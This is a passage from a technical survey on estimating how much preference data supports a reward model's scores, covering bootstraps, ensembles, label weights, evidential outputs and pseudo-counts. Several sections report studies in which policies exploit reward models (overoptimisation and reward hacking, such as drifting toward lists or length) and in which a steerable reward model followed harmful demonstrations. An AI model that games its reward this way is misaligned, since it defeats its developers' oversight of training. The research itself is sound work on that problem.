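The test favoured the parametric bootstrap, though, because the simulated truth was always a fitted model of the same type. With real labels, the parametric bootstrap assumes they are as noisy as the reward model predicts. If annotators disagree more than that, the simulated labels will be too clean and the counts too high. The ordinary bootstrap reuses real labels, so it avoids this error, as does the sandwich estimator.

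### Same patients, very different counts

Thomassen and colleagues then applied the parametric bootstrap to all 23,034 American patients, using the same 15 candidate predictors for each model.

| Model | Median count | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
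| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

The models were almost equally good at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Among patients treated outside the United States, logistic regression gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived in 83% of such pairs, and each of the other models did so in 82%. An ordinary performance report would therefore not have shown the thirteenfold gap between the median counts of logistic regression and the neural network. For a patient with a 7% risk, those medians correspond to standard errors of 0.5 and 1.8 percentage points.

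An effective sample size therefore describes a model and its data together. Neither 2,532 nor 193 is the number of patients in the dataset who resemble the typical patient. Logistic regression assumes that risk follows a fairly simple formula, so it can use even dissimilar patients to estimate a patient's risk, while a flexible network relies more on similar ones. The higher count is only as trustworthy as that assumption. The five models also gave many individual patients quite different risks, and no single model's count includes this disagreement.

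The random forest's median of 4 is probably so low because these counts are for the patients it was trained on. A forest of deep trees can nearly memorise its data. Suppose half of a patient's predicted risk comes from that patient's own outcome and the other half never changes. The prediction then has a quarter of the outcome's variance, so the count is 4. The forest has not seen a new patient's outcome, so that patient's count could be much higher. The forest's good performance on the foreign patients suggests that its predictions for them were much more stable.

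Two reward models trained on the same comparisons, with the same benchmark accuracy, could likewise have counts that differ tenfold. A developer would need to choose a separate minimum count for each type of reward model and calculate counts for responses outside the training comparisons.

### What retraining would cost for a reward model

The parametric bootstrap is easy to apply to comparisons. The developer simulates a new label for each training pair from the fitted Bradley–Terry probability, then retrains the reward model on these labels. Each refit $b$ gives a reward difference $\Delta_b$ between a response and its reference. The effective sample size, in evenly matched comparisons, is 4 divided by the sample variance of the $\Delta_b$.

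This rough calculation assumes a reward model with 8 billion weights, 80,000 comparisons, 500 tokens (word fragments) per prompt and response together, and a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. One pass over the data takes about 2.7 hours, so 200 refits take about 530 chip-hours, which is feasible for a large developer. Scoring a million responses takes 5.6 chip-hours with one model but about 1,100 with 200, and the saved copies occupy 3.2 terabytes. Policy training may need many millions of scores, so most of the compute goes to scoring responses with the refits rather than training them.

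Retraining only the last layer avoids nearly all of this computation and storage. The developer computes each embedding once, which takes 1.3 gigabytes of storage in this example, and fits 200 small logistic regressions to them. A single pass of a response through the network then gives all 200 scores. But this bootstrap estimates the same variance as the last-layer formula, so it is useful mainly as a check on the formula. Both treat the embeddings as fixed and miss the variance that comes from learning them. Retraining low-rank adapters would let the embeddings change, and each copy would take only tens of megabytes. Every copy would still need its own pass over each response.

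Another way to reduce computation is to repeat only the end of training. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, trained five small networks, saved each one 70% of the way through, and repeated the last 30% with simulated outcomes. The change in each network's prediction measures the variance due to the data, and the spread among the five original networks measures the variance due to random training. The method adds only 30% to the computation needed to train the five networks. In a test with 50 networks on four simulated datasets, the sum of the two variances was within 5% of the true total on three and 22% too high on the fourth.

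The shortcut works less well for reward models. Sluijterman and colleagues trained for 80 passes, so the last 30% of training still covered every case many times. Most reward models are trained for only one pass over their comparisons, so repeating the last 30% would change only 30% of the labels. The refits would leave out much of the variance due to the other 70%, so the counts would be too high.

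Sluijterman and colleagues also found that the variance due to the data fell roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ cases, more slowly than the $1/N$ that theory predicts. If reward models behave the same way, four times as many comparisons would only double the counts.

### Refits can agree because there are no data

Retraining measures sampling variance, which under a ridge penalty falls to zero where there are no data. A small calculation shows how the count goes wrong as the data thin out. Consider one direction in weight space, with weight $w$. Let $a$ be the information that the comparisons provide about $w$, so that they are worth $4a$ evenly matched comparisons, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the ridge penalty. Without the penalty, the estimate $w_{\text{data}}$ would vary from one sample to the next with variance $1/a$. The penalty pulls it towards zero:

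$$\hat w = \frac{a}{a+\lambda}\, w_{\text{data}} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat w) = \frac{a^2}{(a+\lambda)^2}\cdot\frac{1}{a} = \frac{a}{(a+\lambda)^2}$$

The posterior variance is $1/(a+\lambda)$, which is nearly the same when data are plentiful. For $\lambda = 1$, a unit difference in this direction has the following evenly matched counts:

| Information $a$ | Comparisons in the data, $4a$ | Count from sampling variance | Count from posterior variance |
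|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 108 | 104 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 48 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 4 |

The prior adds four comparisons to every posterior count. The sampling count is lowest at $a = \lambda$, where it equals $16\lambda$, and rises on both sides. A developer who rejected every response with a sampling count below 10 would reject none here.

The spread of the refits does not include the error caused by the penalty, because every refit shares it. On average, the penalty pulls the estimate away from the true weight $w$ by $\lambda w/(a+\lambda)$. If the true weights have variance $1/\lambda$, as they do under the prior, the average square of this error is $\lambda/(a+\lambda)^2$. Adding it to the sampling variance gives exactly $1/(a+\lambda)$, the posterior variance.

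Neural networks can have this problem without any explicit penalty, because every refit normally starts from the same pretrained weights and training barely moves them in directions that no comparison tests. In the earlier example with three weights, the reward for a real citation is $wa_1$ and the reward for an invented one is $wa_2$. Suppose each refit starts with all three weights at 1 and trains on new labels for the 100 pairs that differ by a real citation. Training moves $w$ and $a_1$ by equal amounts and leaves $a_2$ alone, so the invented citation's reward changes half as much as the real one's and has a quarter of the variance. The real citation therefore gets a count of about 79 and the invented one about 315, although no annotator saw an invented citation.

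*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) demonstrates the failure with small networks and eleven data points in a row. The outcome is zero at every point except the rightmost. Networks trained on all the data from different random starts fit the points exactly and make almost the same predictions everywhere. Bootstrapped networks make widely different predictions to the right of the data, because some of their samples leave out the nonzero point. Their predictions are almost identical to the left of the data, where every sample contains only zeros.

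The same paper describes a remedy: give each network its own random prior. In the ridge example, refit $b$ would draw a random value $w_0$ with variance $1/\lambda$ and penalise the distance from $w_0$ instead of from zero. The labels then contribute $a/(a+\lambda)^2$ to the variance across refits and the draws of $w_0$ contribute $\lambda/(a+\lambda)^2$, which again add up to the posterior variance. Where there are no data, each refit stays at its own $w_0$, so the variance across refits equals the prior variance $1/\lambda$, as it should.

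*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) finds that random priors improve an ensemble considerably. Bootstrapping helps further when some inputs have much noisier outcomes than others, but adds little when the noise is even and the priors are well tuned. A reward model would probably need both, because annotators agree almost unanimously on some pairs and split on others, which makes the noise very uneven. The right scale for the random priors is hard to determine for a pretrained network with billions of weights, and that scale directly sets the effective sample size wherever data are scarce.

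### What random seeds measure

In most published reward model ensembles, the members are trained on the same data, without bootstrapping, and differ only in the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. This follows *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, which reported good results from random starts and shuffling alone. The disagreement between such models measures how much the predictions vary with the randomness in training, but not how much they would change with different labels.

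Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the two sources separately. On each of four classification tasks they made up to 25 reweighted versions of the training data and trained up to 25 networks with different seeds on each version. They measured uncertainty by mutual information, which is how much a new label would be expected to reveal about the model's weights. With enough data and a correct model, the mutual information for a yes-or-no outcome is approximately

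$$I \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2\,p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2n_*}$$

The first step is their result, and the second follows from the definition of effective sample size. A count of 100 therefore corresponds to a mutual information of 0.005, and their comparison of the two sources also roughly holds for counts.

The seeds contributed more uncertainty than the data on all four tasks. Uncertainty from the data was 11% as large as uncertainty from the seeds for one set of photographs, 30% for another, 37% for a small language model fine-tuned to sort news articles, and 66% for a task with only 900 images of skin lesions. Sluijterman and colleagues found that the data contributed more than the seeds in a regression task when they had fewer than 5,000 cases. No one seems to have made this comparison for a reward model.

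With the news figure, a seed ensemble would miss about a quarter of the total variance and give counts 37% too high. That error is modest, but seed variance also differs from a shortage of data, because averaging more models reduces it. Suppose the seeds contribute a variance of 1 to a reward difference and the data contribute 0.37. With the same comparisons, the count is 2.9 for a single reward model, 7.0 for the average of five, and 10.8 for the average of a very large ensemble. Reports should therefore specify whether a count is for one model's score or an average.

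Variance across seeds can be a poor measure of data support, as an experiment in *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) shows. Banerjee and Gopalan trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, froze everything below the last layer, and added nine more heads. They then trained all ten heads, each with 2,048 weights, on the same data. The variance of the reward across the heads averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, and the heads also disagreed about the difference in reward between chosen and rejected responses.

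The heads probably disagree mostly because training stopped before it erased the effect of their random starting weights. Logistic regression on fixed embeddings normally has a single best solution when comparisons far outnumber weights, so fully trained heads should give nearly the same scores. Taken literally, a variance of 4 would mean that a score is supported by one comparison, but longer training would raise such counts without adding any data.

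### Small ensembles give noisy counts

Even if an ensemble measures the right variance, a few members can't estimate it well. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) points out that, if predictions are normally distributed, a variance estimated from $K$ members has a relative error of $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, or about 71% with five members.

The error is worse for the count, because dividing by a variance estimate that is too small gives a very large number. With five members, the estimated count is on average twice the true value. The last column of the table gives the range that would contain 95% of estimates if the true count were 20.

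| Members | Relative error of the variance | Estimated count when the truth is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 5 to 790 |
| 5 | 71% | 7 to 165 |
| 10 | 47% | 9 to 67 |
| 20 | 32% | 12 to 43 |
| 200 | 10% | 17 to 25 |

With an ensemble of five, a response whose true count is 10 has a 14% chance of getting an estimate above 30. A policy that searches for responses with high scores and high counts would find many of these overestimates. The 200 refits that Thomassen and colleagues use are therefore not excessive if the aim is to report a number that people can trust as it stands.

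### Early tests on language reward models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, were among the first to try ensembles on reward models for text. They started from pretrained language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used human comparisons of summaries as training data. For each ensemble member, they initialized a new last layer at random and gave each comparison a random weight of either 0 or 2, a form of the ordinary bootstrap. They then trained the whole network on the weighted comparisons.

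They first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label, up to a total of 4,096. Picking the pairs on which the members disagreed most didn't produce a better reward model than picking at random, as it should have if the ensemble's uncertainty were informative. Two other selection rules also failed to beat random selection. To test the uncertainty directly, they trained one model on all the human labels, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels simulated from those probabilities. The rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its actual error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Bootstrapping made no significant difference.

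Gleave and Irving conclude that the uncertainty estimates are poor, probably because all members start from the same pretrained model and remain too similar. But the correlation of 0.36 is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because variance describes the typical size of an error, while any single error also depends on chance. If the true variances typically differed from their average by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, even the true variances would have a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with the errors. The labelling experiment is also ambiguous because, as Gleave and Irving acknowledge, random selection may simply work well for summaries.

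Later work had more success using ensembles to restrain a policy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then trained five reward models that differed only in their seeds, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the five models' average reward, their lowest reward, or their average minus a penalty for variance.

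In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, using the ensemble's lowest reward and penalising variance both prevented overoptimisation. Averaging the rewards still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-reward and variance-penalty methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to stop it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

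Coste and colleagues also tracked the disagreement between ensemble members during reinforcement learning. When the policy maximised the average reward with clean labels, the variance nearly tripled, so an effective sample size based on the average variance would have fallen to about a third. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times without the variance penalty but only by 20% with it. Policies therefore drift towards responses on which the members disagree. Four members performed about as well as five, even though a variance estimated from so few is very inaccurate. An ensemble can apparently discourage the worst responses even when it is too small to estimate the effective sample size accurately.

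### Different pretraining, shared mistakes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested Gleave and Irving's proposed explanation. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the seed within each size. They fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size, in groups of five that shared a pretrained model.

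On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often disagreed about which of many responses was best. Two models with different pretraining picked the same best summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models with the same pretraining. The summaries that a model picked received an average score of 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining therefore reveal less than half as much overrating as models with different pretraining.

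Ensembles of five reward models improved the results, and independently pretrained members helped most. Under a larger reward model, the best-of-64 summaries scored higher than the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when selected with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with one that varied the pretraining seed.

The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. On a dialogue task, halving the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judge's score from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single model. With the fine-tuning ensemble the score fell from 1.50 to 0.04, and with the pretraining ensemble from 1.75 to 1.22. Averaging over different pretrained models therefore greatly reduced overoptimisation, but the score still fell.

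Independent pretraining probably helps because it works like the random priors described above. Each member has a different starting point, and where the comparisons provide little information, its rewards still reflect its own pretraining. The resulting disagreement is closer to posterior variance than the disagreement between refits from a single starting point. But pretraining on the same kind of text with the same architecture makes the members similar in many ways, so their starting points vary less than a good prior would require.

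Eisenstein and colleagues found several faults that their ensembles did not prevent. On the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly half of the responses from policies trained against three of the five members, and from the policy trained against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length in one task and, in another that rewarded factual accuracy, became short and left out numbers. When reward models all give such responses similarly high scores, the variance is low and the effective sample size is high.

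They suggest that policies move into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Refits that agree because they lack data would behave like this, although shared faults in the labels could also contribute. Later theory supports their main finding. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that growing the ensemble leads to the policy that maximizes the members' average reward, including any bias they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes that disagreement reveals errors particular to one judge but not errors common to all.

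Researchers still use small ensembles because they are easy to train. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), for instance, takes both the reward and its uncertainty from three 1.7-billion-parameter models trained with bootstrap resampling. Resampling includes the variation from the data, which an ensemble that varies only the seed misses. But three models are too few to give a usable estimate of the effective sample size, since a true value of 20 could easily appear as 5 or as several hundred.

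## Counts obtained without a variance: label weights, evidence outputs and density

Retraining a reward model 200 times gives a fairly reliable variance, but each response must then be scored by all 200 models. Some methods get a count without a variance: they calculate how much each training label contributed to a prediction, train the network to output a count alongside its score, or measure how common similar inputs are in the training data.

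### Predictions as weighted sums of labels

Many models predict with a weighted sum of their training labels:

$$f(x) = \sum_i s_i(x)\, y_i$$

Here $s_i(x)$ is the weight of label $i$ in the prediction for input $x$. Suppose the labels are independent, have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and would get the same weights whatever their values. The prediction then has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i(x)^2$. An average of $n_*$ labels has variance $\sigma^2/n_*$, so the noise cancels and nobody has to estimate it:

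$$n_* = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i(x)^2}$$

The simplest case is the k-nearest-neighbours method, which averages the labels of the $k$ training cases closest to the input. Each label has weight $1/k$, so the squared weights add up to $1/k$ and the count is $k$. Unequal weights lower the count. If one label has a weight of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, 51 labels contribute to the prediction, but the squared weights add up to 0.255, so the count is 3.9.

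For least squares, the weights are $x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$. Their squares add up to

$$x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X(X^\top X)^{-1}x = x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x$$

which is the leverage, so this formula gives the same count as before.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, use the weights to measure how complex a fitted model is. For $n$ training labels and any set of $m$ inputs, they define the effective number of parameters as

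$$p = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_j)^2$$

For least squares on its own training data, $p$ is the number of coefficients. The ratio $n/p$ is the count above for a single input, and the harmonic mean of the inputs' counts for several. When the weights add up to 1, Curth and colleagues describe $n/p$ as an effective number of nearest neighbours.

"A U-turn on Double Descent" tries to explain double descent, in which a model's test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. In its experiments with trees, boosting and linear regression, the effective number of parameters for unseen inputs stopped growing where the second fall began, although the raw number of parameters kept rising. So a reward model with billions of weights doesn't necessarily have low counts.

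### Forests can average labels from dissimilar cases

A decision tree sorts the training cases into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average label in the input's leaf. Averaging trees into a forest also averages their label weights. In *Why do Random Forests Work?*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) calculate the number of nearest neighbours that would give the same amount of averaging.

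Suppose a forest has 100 trees, each grown until every leaf holds a single training case. An input almost identical to a training case may reach that case's leaf in every tree, giving a count of 1, while an input unlike anything in the data may reach a different case in each tree, giving a count of 100. In simulations with 500 training cases, forests averaged over more labels for unseen inputs than for training inputs, and the number of labels increased with the randomness used to build the trees.

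The count of 100 correctly reflects the noise reduction, since averaging 100 labels cancels more noise than copying one. But the 100 cases need not resemble the input, or even one another, so a forest's high count can result from having no similar cases.

### Label weights in a neural network

A neural network's prediction is not a weighted sum of labels, but with a squared loss each small training step changes it by nearly such a sum. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, take a new tangent at every step and add up the changes:

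$$f(x) \approx \sum_i s_i(x)\, y_i + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ comes from the network's predictions before training. On a small image classifier, taking a new tangent at each step reduced the approximation error by orders of magnitude compared with taking a single tangent at the start.

A forest's weights always lie between 0 and 1, whereas a network's weights have no upper limit. Jeffares and colleagues tested networks and boosted trees on housing data with a growing share of unusual inputs. The similarities used to compute the network's weights grew far beyond their range in training, and the network's error rose faster than the trees'. Larger weights lower the count, so the count would probably fall for these unusual inputs, as it should.

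The starting term $c(x)$ causes the opposite problem. If a response's gradients have nothing in common with those of any training comparison, all its label weights are zero and its count is infinite. Refits that agree because there are no data fail in the same way. Jeffares and colleagues saw a milder version when they trained digit classifiers from better starting points. The networks learned faster and used fewer effective parameters, which means higher counts, because they had less left to learn from the labels. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so $c(x)$ could supply much of its score.

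For ordinary averages, a standard correction is to use $(\sum_i s_i)^2/\sum_i s_i^2$ instead. If a penalty shrinks an average of $n$ labels so that each has weight $1/(n+\lambda)$, the corrected count is exactly $n$. The correction doesn't work for comparisons, because the sum of the weights depends on the arbitrary order of the two responses in each training pair. Swapping them reverses the sign of the pair's weight.

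Storage and computation are another obstacle. In the earlier example of a reward model with 8 billion weights and 80,000 comparisons, a single pass in batches of 128 takes 625 steps. Computing the label weights for a new response requires its gradient at every step, so the developer would have to store 625 copies of the model, which take up 10 terabytes. Computing these gradients for a million responses would take about 10,000 chip-hours, roughly nine times as long as scoring the responses with 200 refits. Jeffares and colleagues expect the computational demands to be prohibitive for extremely large networks.

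### When the weights depend on the labels

The formula $1/\sum s_i^2$ assumes that the weights would be the same if the labels were different. This holds for least squares, but a decision tree groups cases using the labels, and a neural network's gradients change as it trains on them. For these models, the formula leaves out the variance from relearning the weights, just as a last-layer variance leaves out the variance from learning the embedding. Curth and colleagues (2024) found that for forests, the effective number of parameters was no longer proportional to the variance, although it still ranked models well by variance.

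A model may not need label-dependent weights to predict well. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, set the weights without using the labels for several kinds of model, including forests and neural networks. These models performed about as well as the usual versions. Allerbo and Schön don't recommend the method for practical use, but their result suggests that a model could keep much of its accuracy with label weights that are simple to interpret.

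Reward models have a further complication, because the logistic loss makes the reward difference a nonlinear function of the labels, even with a frozen embedding. A developer can still calculate how much the difference would change if one label changed slightly. In the linear reward model without a penalty, this sensitivity is

$$s_i = d^\top H^{-1} d_i$$

Label $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, so the approximate variance of the reward difference is

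$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, s_i^2 = d^\top H^{-1}HH^{-1}d = d^\top H^{-1}d = v$$

Label weights leave the evenly matched count at $4/v$, but they show how much each comparison contributes to $v$. In the legal example, each of the four comparisons of legal detail contributes a quarter of the variance for that feature, and the 100 friendliness comparisons contribute nothing. A developer could show the most influential comparisons beside a score, and a lawyer could then judge whether those four cases are similar to the contract in question. This check may be more useful than a small improvement in the count.

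### Wins and losses as the output of a network

A network can also output a count directly. The usual way is to have it predict a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability $z$ and has two parameters:

$$\mathrm{Beta}(z;\alpha,\beta) \propto z^{\alpha-1}(1-z)^{\beta-1}$$

Suppose we know nothing about how often response A beats response B, so we start with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If A then wins 15 comparisons and loses 5, Bayes' rule gives Beta(16, 6), whose parameters are the wins and losses plus one each from the prior. The ratio of the parameters determines the mean, $\mu = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and their sum, the concentration $\tau = \alpha+\beta$, measures how much evidence there is. With 150 wins and 50 losses, the mean would be nearly the same, but the concentration would be 202 instead of 22.

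Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output parameters like these for each input, so a new input needs only one pass through the network. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it uses the Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per outcome.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model of this kind. Its input includes $N$ example comparisons, called demonstrations, which show what sort of response to prefer. The model gives each response a utility $u$ and a confidence score $c$. For a chosen response and a rejected one, these become

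$$\mu = \sigma(u_c - u_r), \qquad \tau = \mathrm{softplus}(c_c) + \mathrm{softplus}(c_r) + 1$$

where softplus is a smooth function that turns any number into a positive one. The mean is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, so only the concentration is new. With $q$ for the predicted distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(\mu\tau, (1-\mu)\tau)$, the training loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}[\log z] + \lambda(N)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Beta}(1,1)\big), \qquad \lambda(N) = \frac{\lambda}{N}$$

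The first term is small when the distribution puts most of its weight on the chosen response winning. The second term penalizes moving away from complete ignorance, and this penalty shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows.

The method achieves its main purpose of letting a reward model change its preferences without retraining. A 4-billion-parameter version scored 60.5% on the RM-Bench test with one demonstration and 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data scored 70.2% without demonstrations. When the demonstrations favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the new model followed them up to 89% of the time.

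The KL term also helped, reducing the average gap between the model's preferences and the intended mixture from 25 percentage points to 10 on a safety dataset, with 32 demonstrations. A policy trained on mathematics with this reward model solved 53.8% of the test problems, compared with 51.4% for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% for one trained with a program that checked the answers.

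In the mathematics experiment, the reward was the utility multiplied by softplus of the confidence score, which Hong and colleagues call a heuristic. Adding 5 to every utility changes none of the preference probabilities, but it raises this product most for the responses with the highest confidence.

### The same ideal concentration for every response

Hong and colleagues prove that, for one training comparison, a unique pair of outputs minimises the loss. If the prior is $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_0,\beta_0)$, the best concentration is

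$$\tau^* = \alpha_0 + \beta_0 + \frac{1}{\lambda(N)}$$

With the uniform prior and their schedule, the ideal concentration after $N$ demonstrations is $2 + N/\lambda$. At their setting of $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 12 with one demonstration, 82 with eight and 642 with 64.

Nothing else enters the formula, so a question similar to thousands in the training data and a legal contract unlike anything in that data have the same ideal concentration of 82 if each comes with eight demonstrations. The relevance of the demonstrations doesn't matter either, so eight examples about poetry count as much as eight about contracts.

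The 82 comes from the proof's best distribution for a single comparison, Beta(81, 1), whose parameters sum to 82. It is as if 80 imaginary annotators had all agreed with the real one. In practice, the annotator's choice is not available to the network in advance. If annotators prefer the first response 70% of the time, average loss is lowest when the 80 votes are split 56 to 24, which still gives a concentration of 82.

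The concentration is therefore not a count of training comparisons. Hong and colleagues designed it to reflect the demonstrations, and state that demonstrations from other prompts are not repeated observations of the pair being judged. They report that a smaller $\lambda$ gave higher concentrations late in training, as the formula predicts, but did not compare concentration with training coverage.

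A trained network won't match the ideal exactly, and its concentration might happen to be lower for unfamiliar responses. The loss gives no reason to expect this, because it is calculated only on training inputs. The same restriction to training data limits Hong and colleagues' claim that the theorem guarantees protection against overoptimisation. The theorem keeps the ideal probability below 1 for training pairs, but a policy can go wrong on responses that resemble none of those pairs.

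### Critics of evidential learning

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out the more general difficulty that a training set contains outcomes but never the correct uncertainty about an outcome's probability. They study the simplest case, a coin. If the loss is the average log loss over probabilities drawn from the predicted distribution, the network minimises it by putting all the weight on the single best probability. The predicted distribution then expresses complete certainty about that probability, whether the network has seen three tosses or three thousand.

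A KL penalty discourages this, but its strength then determines the reported uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues note that a developer could weaken the penalty as data accumulate, but the developer would still be setting the uncertainty. For concentration to track the support for individual responses, the penalty would have to be weaker for well-covered responses, so the developer would already need to know their counts.

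Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in Bengs and colleagues' proofs, which assign an infinitely narrow distribution an entropy of 0 when the correct value is minus infinity. With the correct value, the penalty on complete certainty is infinite, so even a small weight on the penalty prevents it. Shen, Ryu and colleagues prove that several popular methods, including one with the same form of loss as Hong and colleagues' model, instead train models toward a fixed, finite concentration that doesn't depend on the number of training cases. When they trained image classifiers on more and more data, accuracy rose but the reported uncertainty hardly changed.

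A penalty on every toss grows along with the data, so the data never outweigh it. The simulations by Bengs and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their uncertainty shrinks with more tosses. For a fair coin, 100 tosses with $\lambda = 0.1$, 1,000 with $\lambda = 1$ and 10,000 with $\lambda = 10$ all gave an entropy of about 6.5, on a scale from 0 for certainty to about 10 for ignorance. Only the ratio of tosses to $\lambda$ seems to matter. One would expect this pattern from a single penalty on the whole dataset, as with an ordinary Bayesian prior.

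Evidential outputs can still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Mirage* attributes their success to this, and finds that detection generally improves as $\lambda$ gets smaller. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, the smallest value in that test, the target is about 10,000 imaginary observations per training image. This makes no sense as a count, but it may separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to search results, accepts the criticism and cites the reply that such outputs are a useful heuristic, not an exact measure.

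*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compares the outputs of evidential deep learning with a reference distribution and finds that they don't match. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) replaces the training objective with one based on possibility theory, an alternative way to represent ignorance.

The remedy in *Mirage* is more promising for counts. It trains many models on different subsets of the data, then trains one network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This spread depends on the data, so it gives the concentration a meaningful target. The method was nearly the best at detecting unfamiliar images and identifying wrong predictions, and its advantage was clearest on a dataset with 100 classes.

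For a reward model, a developer could score 100,000 sample responses with 200 refits, then train an extra output to predict the variance of each reward difference. The scoring would take about 110 chip-hours at the earlier rate, and new responses would then need only one pass. The samples should include responses from the policy, which is easy because this step needs no human labels. The extra output would also reproduce the refits' mistakes, including their agreement where there are no data.

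### Pseudo-counts from density and coin flips

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced a similar problem with exploration. An agent learns faster if it gets a bonus for visiting states it has rarely seen, but in a video game almost every screen is slightly different, so exact visit counts would nearly all be 0 or 1.

Bellemare and colleagues proposed pseudo-counts in 2016 as a way around this. They train a density model, which assigns a probability $\rho$ to each state, then show it the state once more and record the new probability $\rho'$. If the model behaved like a table of $\hat n$ past visits, $\hat N$ of them to this state, the probabilities would be

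$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \hat N = \frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If observing a state raises the probability the density model gives it from 1% to 1.099%, the rise implies ten earlier visits, while a rise from 1% to 2% implies only one. The model shares probability between similar states, so a new screen that resembles familiar ones can have a high pseudo-count.

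In 2023, Lobel and colleagues showed how to estimate visit counts without a density model. They label every visit with a coin flip, +1 or −1, and train a network to predict the labels. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction for each state is the average of that state's flips. After $n$ visits, the expected square of that average is $1/n$. A network with 100 outputs, each trained on its own set of flips, can estimate $n$ to within about 14%.

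The coin-flip method is closely related to label weights. If a model predicts with fixed label weights $s_i$, its average squared output on coin-flip labels is $\sum s_i^2$, so a developer can get the count without calculating the weights. The method could be applied to a reward model by replacing every preference label with a coin flip and training the difference between two outputs to match the flip. In the legal example with a linear model, one unit of legal detail would get a count of 4 and ten units would get 0.04, close to the evenly matched counts of 3.1 and 0.03.

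With a frozen embedding, this would take little compute, because it only involves training an extra layer. If the whole network trains on the coins, it will learn features that differ from the reward model's, and the count will reflect similarity under the features it learned. Like an ensemble, the method needs a random prior, because otherwise the count can be infinite where there are no data.

Offline reinforcement learning uses counts for the opposite purpose, to penalize rarely tried actions. The agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones, so a high estimated value for a rarely tried action is more likely to be an error than a discovery. A common method subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the estimated value of an action that appears $n$ times in the record. Zhu and colleagues' penalty for reward models has the same form when all comparisons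 are evenly matched.

### Posterior networks

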